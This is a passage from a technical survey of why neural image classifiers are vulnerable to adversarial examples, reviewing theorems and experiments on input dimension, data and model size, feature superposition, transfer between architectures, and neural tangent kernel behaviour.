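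Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put the blame on classifiers rather than images. Consider one neuron with $d$ inputs. Engineers usually give the initial weights a variance of $1/d$, so that the output has the same typical size for any $d$. Each weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves all $d$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the output changes by about

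$$\varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had expected growth in proportion to $d$ because they did not account for the weights shrinking. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Their theorems do not cover residual networks.

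To test whether the rule still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. This adds no information, so the predictive patterns stay the same. They trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the input gradients and the vulnerability grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, which implies a factor of 8 between the smallest and largest images. Adversarial training weakened the effect and nearly removed it when the training was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

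The perturbation budget in this experiment was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. First-order estimates should be accurate at that scale, so the result is compatible with the strong curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found over larger distances.

Copying each pixel $k$ times multiplies the squared distance between any two images by $k$, so a Gaussian kernel with a length scale $\sqrt k$ times as long gives the same Gram matrix and weights. If an attacker changes the copies of one pixel by different amounts, the differences move the image perpendicular to the flat subspace that contains the data. This movement cannot change a Gaussian machine's label if $b=0$. Only the average change to the copies matters, and it cannot exceed the budget. The prediction is therefore that a Gaussian machine with $b=0$ is exactly as robust at 256 pixels per side as at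 32.

The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network gives the same result to first order if the untrained network outputs zero. Otherwise the random initial function remains in the trained network, and its gradient points in all directions, including those in which the data never vary. Enlarging the images should therefore make very wide fully connected networks more fragile if they start from random outputs, but not if they start from zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this, but they found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, which is consistent with it. They suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data.

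### The amount of data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples standard and robust classification need. In their main model, the two classes have centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$ of length about $\sqrt d$, and every coordinate has noise with standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because the noise mostly averages out over the $d$ coordinates. Robust classification needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is a constant of at most 1/4.

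The proof is based on how well the learner can estimate $\theta$ from $n$ examples. The best estimate is a scaled-down average of the examples, and when $n$ is small, this estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. The attacker can therefore subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The $n$ examples then give the learner no way to tell the two classes apart, so it misclassifies half of the inputs on average.

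This limit applies to every learning algorithm, including kernel machines whose kernel depends on the data. It is compatible with the kernel view but distinct from it.

A second model shows that the kernel can still matter a great deal. In it, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation that changes each coordinate by less than 1, and a classifier that rounds first needs only one example to be robust.

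We can write both classifiers as kernel machines, one with $K(x,z)=x\cdot z$ and the other with $K(x,z)=T(x)\cdot T(z)$, where $T$ does the rounding. On unperturbed data $T(x)=x$, so the two machines have identical Gram matrices, eigenvalues, weights and predictions, yet only the one that rounds is robust. Robustness therefore cannot be determined from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix alone. It depends on how kernel values change when the input leaves the data.

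In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones. The best classifiers have since scored far above 47% on attacked images.

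A shortage of data can explain why adversarial training works much better on training images than on test images, but not why ordinary training on the same images gives a robust accuracy of zero.

### The size of the model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a similar limit for the number of parameters $p$. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with an average squared error $E$ below $\sigma^2$. Its steepest slope, or Lipschitz constant, is then at least about

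$$\frac{\sigma^2-E}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The argument starts from the fact that, in high dimension $d$, a function with a maximum slope of $L$ has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The probability that one such fixed function matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

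The theorem assumes that smooth functions of the inputs stay close to their averages, as they do for points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption for bounded data and obtains a weaker lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

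Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They guessed that MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which would require one to ten million parameters. In earlier adversarial training experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

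Size is at most a necessary condition for robustness. The two WideResNet-28-10 models from the leaderboard are the same size, but only one is robust, so by the contrast test the law is not a full explanation.

Kernel machines satisfy the size requirement automatically, since they store all $nd$ numbers in their training data. In fact, Bubeck and Sellke use a sum of similarity functions to show that the bound is achievable. They place a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training point, with the label as its height:

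$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g(r)=0\text{ for }r\ge1.$$

If all training points are at least 1 apart, this function fits every label and its slope stays moderate. But it outputs zero for new inputs that are not close to any training point, so a smooth fit can be useless as a classifier.

The law also applies equally to all models of a given size, whatever their kernels. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) derives sharper laws for random features and neural tangent kernels, the kind of result needed to support the kernel view.

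### Features that share directions

A newer group of accounts looks inside the network. A layer with $m$ units has only $m$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

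for directions of length 1. The sum is interference from other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. A hundred unrelated features with an overlap of 0.05 and an activation of 0.2 each add up to an interference of 1, as much as fully activating feature $j$.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks represented more of them and mostly became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped markedly when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference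 of the robust one.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. But activations in robust networks may instead vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so this experiment cannot show that superposition causes fragility.

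They also counted active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network. On average, clean images activated 126 features, images from a one-step attack 128, and images from an iterated attack 351. The increase under the iterated attack fits the account, but the one-step attack evidently works without activating many extra features at that stage.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner intervention. Its synthetic task gave each class its own input coordinates, which made it possible to check whether a perturbation had changed the true class. A linear network had to pass the information through a narrow layer. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When the width was fixed, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy. This establishes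 that having classes share directions in the layer can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples.

They also found that the perturbations from an iterated attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps. This match is less informative than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the input gradient of the margin between two classes. Any good attack should follow that gradient, whether or not there are shared directions.

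Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and used the final weights to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this pattern probably follows from the algebra, because two dimensions leave few ways for the class scores to move. The weak correlation with ten dimensions suggests that overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on ordinary ten-class networks, whose last hidden layers are usually much wider. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the analysis did not recover features from those layers and that the evidence from deep networks is more indirect.

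In kernel terms, superposition is a statement about similarity. The part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last layer's weights is

$$h(x)\cdot h(z)=\sum_{i,j}a_i(x)\,a_j(z)\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

If all feature directions were perpendicular, two images with no features in common would have a similarity of zero. When features share directions, such images can look similar, and the attacker increases this false similarity. This account restates part of the kernel view, but adds that a network would learn such a kernel because it has more features than dimensions.

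### Transfer between architectures

Adversarial examples often fool networks that the attacker never used, and a good account of fragility should predict when this happens. Accounts based on input dimension and model size do not predict this, because these factors affect how steep a function is but not which perturbations are harmful. The other accounts predict it better. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, for example, one perturbation per class works against every learner, because all learners lack the same information about $\theta$.

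Ilyas and colleagues predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks that rely on the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on normal test images were also fooled more often by ordinary adversarial examples from a ResNet-50. This is good evidence for shared patterns, though five architectures is a small sample.

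Stevinson and colleagues argue that transfer depends on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way. They varied the correlations between inputs in the synthetic task and trained networks from different random starts. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when correlations partly fixed the arrangement and 98% when they almost fully fixed it. Here the data determine the geometry of the features, which in turn determines transfer, so the data and geometry explanations describe steps in the same causal process.

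The evidence from other kinds of classifier is mixed. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Adversarial examples transferred within every type and often between types, but neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted examples made for other types better than the rest did. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) similarly found that perturbations made for ReLU networks often fooled support vector machines, while those made for support vector machines fooled networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

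Shared patterns in the data do not by themselves explain why transfer should work better in one direction. A first-order calculation suggests one possible reason. Let $\theta$ now be the angle between the input gradients of models A and B, and $r_B$ the distance from the input to B's boundary. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ made for A fools B if

$$\varepsilon\cos\theta > r_B.$$

The angle is the same in both directions, but the distances can differ. With $\varepsilon=1$, $\cos\theta=0.3$, $r_A=0.5$ and $r_B=0.25$, the attack made for A also works on B, but the attack made for B fails on A.

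The kernel view could turn this into a prediction, because in wide networks the kernel and the training data determine both the gradients and the distances. The evidence so far is incomplete. Among the kernels Tsilivis and Kempe studied, the eigenvector features that looked alike tend to be the robust ones, but transfer depends on whether the fragile features match. The five architectures in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues learned from the same images, so the differences in transfer between them must come from the models. A kernel account would add to the data account if it could predict those differences from the architectures alone.

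## Whether networks are fragile only when they behave like fixed kernels

If a fixed kernel were the cause of adversarial examples, networks in the kernel regime would be fragile, and networks whose tangent kernel changes during training would be robust. There are theorems about both kinds of network, and those about the kernel regime build on an earlier result that a network with random weights is fragile before training.

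### Fragile before training

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 at random and the entries of $w_j$ are independent normal numbers with variance $1/d$. The input has $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The proof combines three facts about such a network:

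- The output is of order 1, because the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. For ReLU units its variance is about 1/2.
- The input gradient is not small. For ReLU units its squared length is also about 1/2.
- The gradient hardly changes within a distance much shorter than $\sqrt d$, so the function is nearly linear there.

The distance to the decision boundary is therefore about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, which is of order 1, while the input has length $\sqrt d$. One step along the gradient changes the sign of the output.

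A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so its length is $\sqrt{3072}$ = 55.4 if the inputs have a root mean square of 1. The output and the gradient both have a typical size of 0.71, so the typical perturbation has length 1, and a step of length 2 is enough to flip the sign of the output in about 95% of random networks. A step of length 1 turns the input by only 0.018 radians, which switches about 0.6% of the ReLU units on or off and changes the gradient by roughly 11% of its length, so the linear estimate is fairly good. If the pixel values instead have a root mean square of 0.5, the image has length 27.7 and the typical perturbation has length 0.5, which is also the common $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10.

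In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, which implies $f(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x f(x)$. The distance to the boundary, as a fraction of the input's length, is then the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. With random weights, the gradient is unrelated to the input, and two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/55 in absolute value.

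Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof for Euclidean perturbations in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before, and used many tiny gradient steps with a total length of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. They also attacked trained networks, which their theorem does not cover. These networks had 2 to 8 layers and classified MNIST digits as even or odd, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images, a perturbation a few units long was enough to change the classification.

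The proof by Bubeck and his co-authors allowed wide networks, but for ReLU units it required the width to stay below roughly $e^{d^{0.24}}$. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to networks of any constant depth. But they also found that if the depth grows like a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can be so close to a constant function that it has no adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same question for convolutional networks.

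The limit on width excluded infinite width, the only case in which the kernel description is exact. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed this limit. The key step was to show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, without requiring this in every direction. The proof also covers Gaussian processes, which random networks become at infinite width, so it applies to the random function $f_0$ in the formula for an infinitely wide trained network.

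### Training that stays close to the random start

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, asked whether training in the kernel regime removes this fragility. They used the same two-layer ReLU network but scaled the inputs to length 1 and gave the initial weights variance 1. The untrained gradient then has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39 for 3,072 inputs. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

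- Training moves each weight vector $w_j$ by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $C_0$ is a constant.
- The width $m$ lies between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$.

For a given input, one gradient step of length proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ then changes the sign of the output with high probability over the initial weights.

Training moves the weights too little to remove the large input gradient present at random initialization. The output is a sum of $m$ terms, each scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, so moving every weight vector by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes the output by at most $C_0$. The change in the weights also changes the input gradient by at most $C_0$. In addition, of order $\sqrt m$ units switch on or off, but their effect on the gradient is small compared with $\sqrt d$ when the network is wide. After training, the output is therefore still of order 1 and the gradient still of order $\sqrt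 d$.

The theorem covers every network whose weights are within this distance of their initial values, regardless of how it was trained. Adversarial training therefore does not help unless it moves the weights further. For any inputs of norm 1, perturbations of size about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to make the error at least 90%.

Wang and colleagues checked the scaling on MNIST 0s and 1s, resizing the images to between 25 and 784 pixels. Ordinary training reached a test error below 1% with the weights still inside the allowed region, and the smallest successful perturbation shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. They then trained adversarially, pulling the weights back into that region after every step. With 1,000 units and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy under PGD fell sharply to zero once the perturbation budget exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$.

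A rough calculation gives a similar result. About half the units are on for any input, so training can raise the output by at most $C_0/2 = 5$. Adding the initial 0.7 and dividing by a gradient of length $\sqrt{d/2}$ gives a distance of at most about $8/\sqrt d$, if the gradient keeps its length.

With the budget fixed at 0.2, the networks became completely robust to PGD when their weights could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt m$. This suggests that robustness may require leaving the kernel regime, but the necessary movement was small. In a network with 1,000 units, each weight vector moved about 0.79, less than 3% of its initial length of about 28.

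### Perturbations confined to few dimensions

Some attackers search among a small number of directions without seeing the gradient. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) describes one such attack on ImageNet that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. The paper works out when a $k$-dimensional subspace contains a successful perturbation.

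The budget an attacker needs when restricted to a subspace depends on how much of the gradient lies in it. The gradient's projection onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the unrestricted budget. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the classifier is linear, with its boundary through the origin. Then 68% of the inputs it classifies as positive lie within a distance of 1 of the boundary. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 55$, the attacker can move these inputs across the boundary with a budget of about 7.5, far below the typical input length of 55.

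Dohmatob and his co-authors' result also holds for two-layer networks in the kernel regime, using bounds that Wang and colleagues proved. In this setting, the share of the gradient in the subspace has to exceed a fixed constant, but a random 55-dimensional subspace contains a share of only 0.13, which shrinks as $d$ grows. The theorem is therefore more useful for subspaces that an attacker has chosen by looking at many gradients, which work well if the gradients at different inputs mostly share a few directions. In experiments with a trained convolutional network that separated 0s from 8s, the measured success rates were at least as high as the predicted lower bounds.

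### How much depends on the starting output

The theorem by Wang and colleagues does not seem to show that kernel behaviour alone is enough to make a network fragile. The proof relies on the random function that the network computes before training, and a network can have the same kernel without starting from that function.

Take two training points in $d$ dimensions, $e_1$ and $-e_1$, whose first coordinates are 1 and −1 and whose other coordinates are zero. Label them +1 and −1. Then train the hidden weights of an infinitely wide network of this kind to zero squared loss. Its kernel is the one from Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, $K(x,z) = \big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{\theta}{2\pi}\big)\,x\cdot z$, and the Gram matrix is half the identity matrix. If the untrained network outputs zero everywhere, the trained network is

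$$f_\infty(x) = 2K(x,e_1) - 2K(x,-e_1) = x_1.$$

The boundary lies at a distance of 1 from both training points. No classifier that labels both correctly can have a larger margin, because the points are only 2 apart.

If training starts from random outputs instead, it still brings the outputs at the two points to +1 and −1, but $f_0$ remains in the formula and contributes a slope of about 39 when $d$ is 3,072. The boundary is then only about 1/39 = 0.026 away. The kernel, the Gram matrix and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting output.

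This bears on a disagreement about whether robust networks exist in the kernel regime. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial training finds such networks, assuming they exist. Wang and colleagues suggested that this assumption may be wrong. They set aside some differences between the two set-ups as potentially unimportant, including how Gao and colleagues tied the last-layer weights together. If tying the weights makes the network's initial output zero, that difference is important.

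The clearest theorem on kernel networks that start from zero is by Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. They use two identical copies of a network and subtract one output from the other, so the initial output is exactly zero. Their problem is regression rather than classification: the network has to estimate a function $f^*$ from $n$ noisy examples, and the attacker may move each test input by up to $r$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error at the worst point within reach,

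$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}|\hat f(x')-f^*(x)|^2\Big].$$

If $f^*$ has smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s$ derivatives), the best worst-case risk that any method can achieve is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

When $s > d/2$, a sufficiently wide network matches this rate if training stops at the right time, because early stopping keeps the RKHS norm from growing. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the risk is at least proportional to $\log(n r^d)$, which grows without limit if $n r^d$ does.

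The experiments agree with the theory. Adversarial risk fell and then rose during training on two artificial data sets and on a medical one with ten variables. In one dimension, a network with 100,000 units and ten training points ended up with sharp spikes exactly at the noisy points. Hou and his co-authors also examined a kernel with a narrow peak added. A machine with this kernel can fit noisy labels while its clean error goes to zero, but its adversarial risk still diverges.

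Kernel behaviour therefore does not by itself make a network fragile. A network in the kernel regime can be as robust as the problem allows if its initial outputs are zero and training stops before it fits the noise. But most practical networks start with random outputs, so Wang and colleagues' theorem may describe the more typical case.

### Networks that leave the kernel regime

To find out whether kernel behaviour is necessary, we need networks that are free to move far from their start. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with both layers trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its weights keep growing and their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order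 conditions for a solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Gradient flow tends towards networks that separate the training examples with small weights. In a linear classifier, this tendency also maximises the distance from the examples to the decision boundary, but Vardi and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network it can leave the boundary close to the examples.

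Their simplest example has $d$ training inputs, all perpendicular to each other and of length $\sqrt d$, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. It compares two networks with different biases. Both have one hidden unit per training input, with weights pointing towards that input, and both output exactly the correct labels.

| | Bias of −1 in each unit | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| Units that a small perturbation can affect | One | All |
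| Perturbation that changes the label, in general | At least $\sqrt d/2$ | At most $2\sqrt2$ |
| The same for 3,072 inputs | At least 27.7 | At most 2.8 |
| Squared size of the weights for 3,072 inputs | 6,148 | 111 |

The squared sizes assume that we rescale the two layers to make the total as small as possible without changing the outputs. In the network with biases, each input turns on one unit and is far from turning on any other. Without biases, each input turns on one unit but sits exactly at the threshold of all the others. An attacker can then switch on half of the units at once with a small change to the input, and their small contributions add up. Because the biases make the total larger, a preference for small weights favours the network without them, which is the fragile one.

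The theorem shows that this happens more generally. It assumes that the training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and that there are not too many of them. For $n$ examples, of which at least a share $c$ belongs to each class, a single vector then changes the label of every training example, added for one class and subtracted for the other:

$$z = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 n}}\right).$$

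Yet under the same assumptions there is always a two-layer network that classifies the training set correctly and withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Vardi and colleagues proved this only for training examples, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. In their model, the $d$-dimensional inputs form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$, and every example in a cluster has the same label. With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, or about 64 per cluster when $d = 3{,}072$, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes almost all of these classifications, provided each label has a fixed share of the clusters. A robust network again exists. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of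 the nearest training example gives a robust classifier.

The trained network responds to all $k$ cluster directions at every input. So the attacker moves about $1/k$ of the distance to another cluster in each of $k$ perpendicular directions, instead of travelling the whole distance. The combined move has length of only about $\sqrt k\cdot\sqrt d/k = \sqrt{d/k}$.

Frei and colleagues state that their networks learn features and are not in the kernel regime. These networks are also fragile for a different reason than the ones Wang and colleagues studied. In the limit, each hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs and retains nothing of its random initial value. The harmful direction depends only on the data, so it is the same for every network that gradient flow might reach.

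This could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the random-start account does not. Bubeck and his co-authors point out that in a random ReLU network, one direction, $\sum_j a_jw_j$, is adversarial for every input. But this direction depends on the random weights, so it is nearly perpendicular in two independent networks. Tsilivis and Kempe removed this random part by subtracting the initial output before comparing networks with the kernel.

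So kernel behaviour is not necessary for fragility either. Still, leaving the kernel regime can make robustness possible if the training method is designed to produce it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses two-layer networks as they learn features from data with robust and non-robust patterns, similar to those proposed by Ilyas and colleagues. In this setting, standard training provably leads to a non-robust network and adversarial training to a robust one. Wang and colleagues' theorem rules out that robust result for networks that stay near their random starting point.

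### The theorems at the size of a real image

Most of these theorems describe what happens as the number of inputs grows without limit. The table shows some of their conditions calculated for 3,072 inputs, with unspecified constants set to 1.

| Theorem | Condition | With 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, one hidden layer | Narrowest layer, counting the inputs, at least $(\log d_{\max})^{240}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the widest | Impossible: more than $10^{216}$ units |
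| Wang and colleagues | Width between $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | Impossible: above 230 million and below 1,000 |
| Vardi and colleagues | Few, nearly perpendicular training inputs | At most 1,024 examples, even if exactly perpendicular |
| Frei and colleagues | Few, well-separated clusters | At most 9 clusters, even with perpendicular centres and noise of only 0.018 per coordinate |
| Hou and colleagues, early stopping | Smoothness greater than $d/2$ | More than 1,536 derivatives |

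No width satisfies both limits in Wang and colleagues' theorem until there are about 3 million inputs. The upper limit is probably a by-product of the proof, since Montanari and Wu didn't need one for random networks. Hou and colleagues' result on fitting noise also can't be applied to images in practice, because with a budget of 0.5, the product $n r^d$ exceeds 1 only if there are more than $2^{3072}$ training examples.

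The experiments suggest that the effects occur well outside the conditions that the theorems assume. Wang and colleagues saw the predicted scaling with at most 784 inputs and 100,000 units. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, far more than their theorem allows. At least 92% of the points ended up at nearly the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the labels of all of them. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

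But those experiments used random points with random labels, and training continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. An image classifier stops training long before that, has many layers, and learns from photographs that are far from perpendicular to one another. Its weights may still contain a sizeable random part left from initialization, alongside the data-dependent part that gradient flow favours. One could separate their effects by training several networks on the same images from different random initial weights. The part of the input gradient that the networks share would come from the data and the architecture, and the rest from the initial weights.

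## Whether a different learned kernel makes a network robust

If a network's fragility comes from its tangent kernel, a classifier built on a different learned kernel could be more robust. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tested this by freezing a network's kernel partway through training and fitting a new classifier with it.

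### Training on a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for $t$ epochs, with $t$ between 0 and 100, using either ordinary or attacked images. They then replaced each network with its linear approximation around the current parameters $\theta_t$, and trained that for 100 more epochs on ordinary images. Linearised training keeps the network's existing output, while centred training removes it:

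$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_t) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta-\theta_t), \qquad f_{\mathrm{cen}}(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta-\theta_t).$$

Both formulas use the gradient at $\theta_t$ as a fixed feature map, so the kernel stays the same throughout the second stage. Keeping it fixed also required freezing the running averages in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's activations.

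Under squared loss, the formula for a fully trained, infinitely wide network also applies to linearised training, with the frozen kernel and with $f(x;\theta_t)$ in place of the untrained network. If the network already fits its labels, linearised training has no errors to correct and does not change it, whatever its kernel. Centred training starts from an output of zero and gives the kernel machine $k(x)^\top G^{-1}y$, which has to fit the labels with the frozen kernel alone, so it is the real test of the kernel. Starting from zero also removes the random initial function behind Wang and colleagues' theorem.

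The table gives the results of centred training, averaged over three runs. The attack was PGD with a budget of 4/255. The last three rows come from another experiment, in which the second stage also used attacked images.

| Frozen kernel | Images in second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Ordinary | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.06% | 41.41% |
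| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| Untrained network | Attacked | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| After ordinary training | Attacked | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| After adversarial training | Attacked | 81.23% | 57.50% |

The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 51.77%, and the ordinary network had almost none. So a classifier trained without attacked images was slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network whose kernel it used. More surprisingly, the ordinary network's kernel also gave a fairly robust classifier, although its robust accuracy of 41.41% has a spread of 9.75 points. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 27.35% with the adversarially trained network's kernel, 24.42% for that network itself and 14.16% with the ordinary network's kernel.

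The first three rows are close to an intervention test because only the kernel changes between them. The untrained kernel is a poor comparison because it hardly learned the task. The two trained kernels differ by 14 points in robust accuracy, while the networks they came from differ by about 52 points. If these measurements are right, most of the difference between the two networks does not come from their final kernels.

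Training on attacked images reverses which of the two trained kernels is more robust. Loo and colleagues had no clear explanation for the 76.15%. They suggested that learning the broad structure of the task before the fine structure around each image may help, or that adversarial training is more stable when only the linear weights change.

Engel and colleagues had found the opposite, that their kernel machines were more vulnerable than the networks they came from. One possible reason for the difference is that a support vector machine solves its optimisation problem fully, while 100 epochs of gradient descent may leave the weakest directions of the kernel unfitted. Another possible reason is that PGD worked less well on the centred classifiers.

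### Was the attack strong enough?

PGD follows the input gradient, which in a centred ReLU network can miss jumps in the output that change the label. Take a unit $\max(x-c,0)$ with its threshold at $c=1$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is 0 when $x$ is below 1 and −1 when $x$ is above 1. If training raises $c$ by 1 and the rest of the model contributes 0.5, the centred output is 0.5 below the threshold and −0.5 above it. At $x=0.99$, a step of 0.02 changes the label, but the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

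An ordinary ReLU network does not have this problem, because its output is continuous and its gradient accounts for every change. A standard ResNet-18 has very many ReLU units, and after centring, their jumps could add up to a steep average slope that the gradient does not show. Engel and colleagues avoided this by using sigmoid units.

This makes gradient masking a serious possibility, especially for the 76.15% result. Training in that experiment used the same kind of attack as testing, so it could have lowered the loss by relying on features whose jumps PGD cannot detect. Under attack, this classifier still correctly labelled about 90% of the images it had labelled correctly without the attack, compared with 63% for the adversarially trained network.

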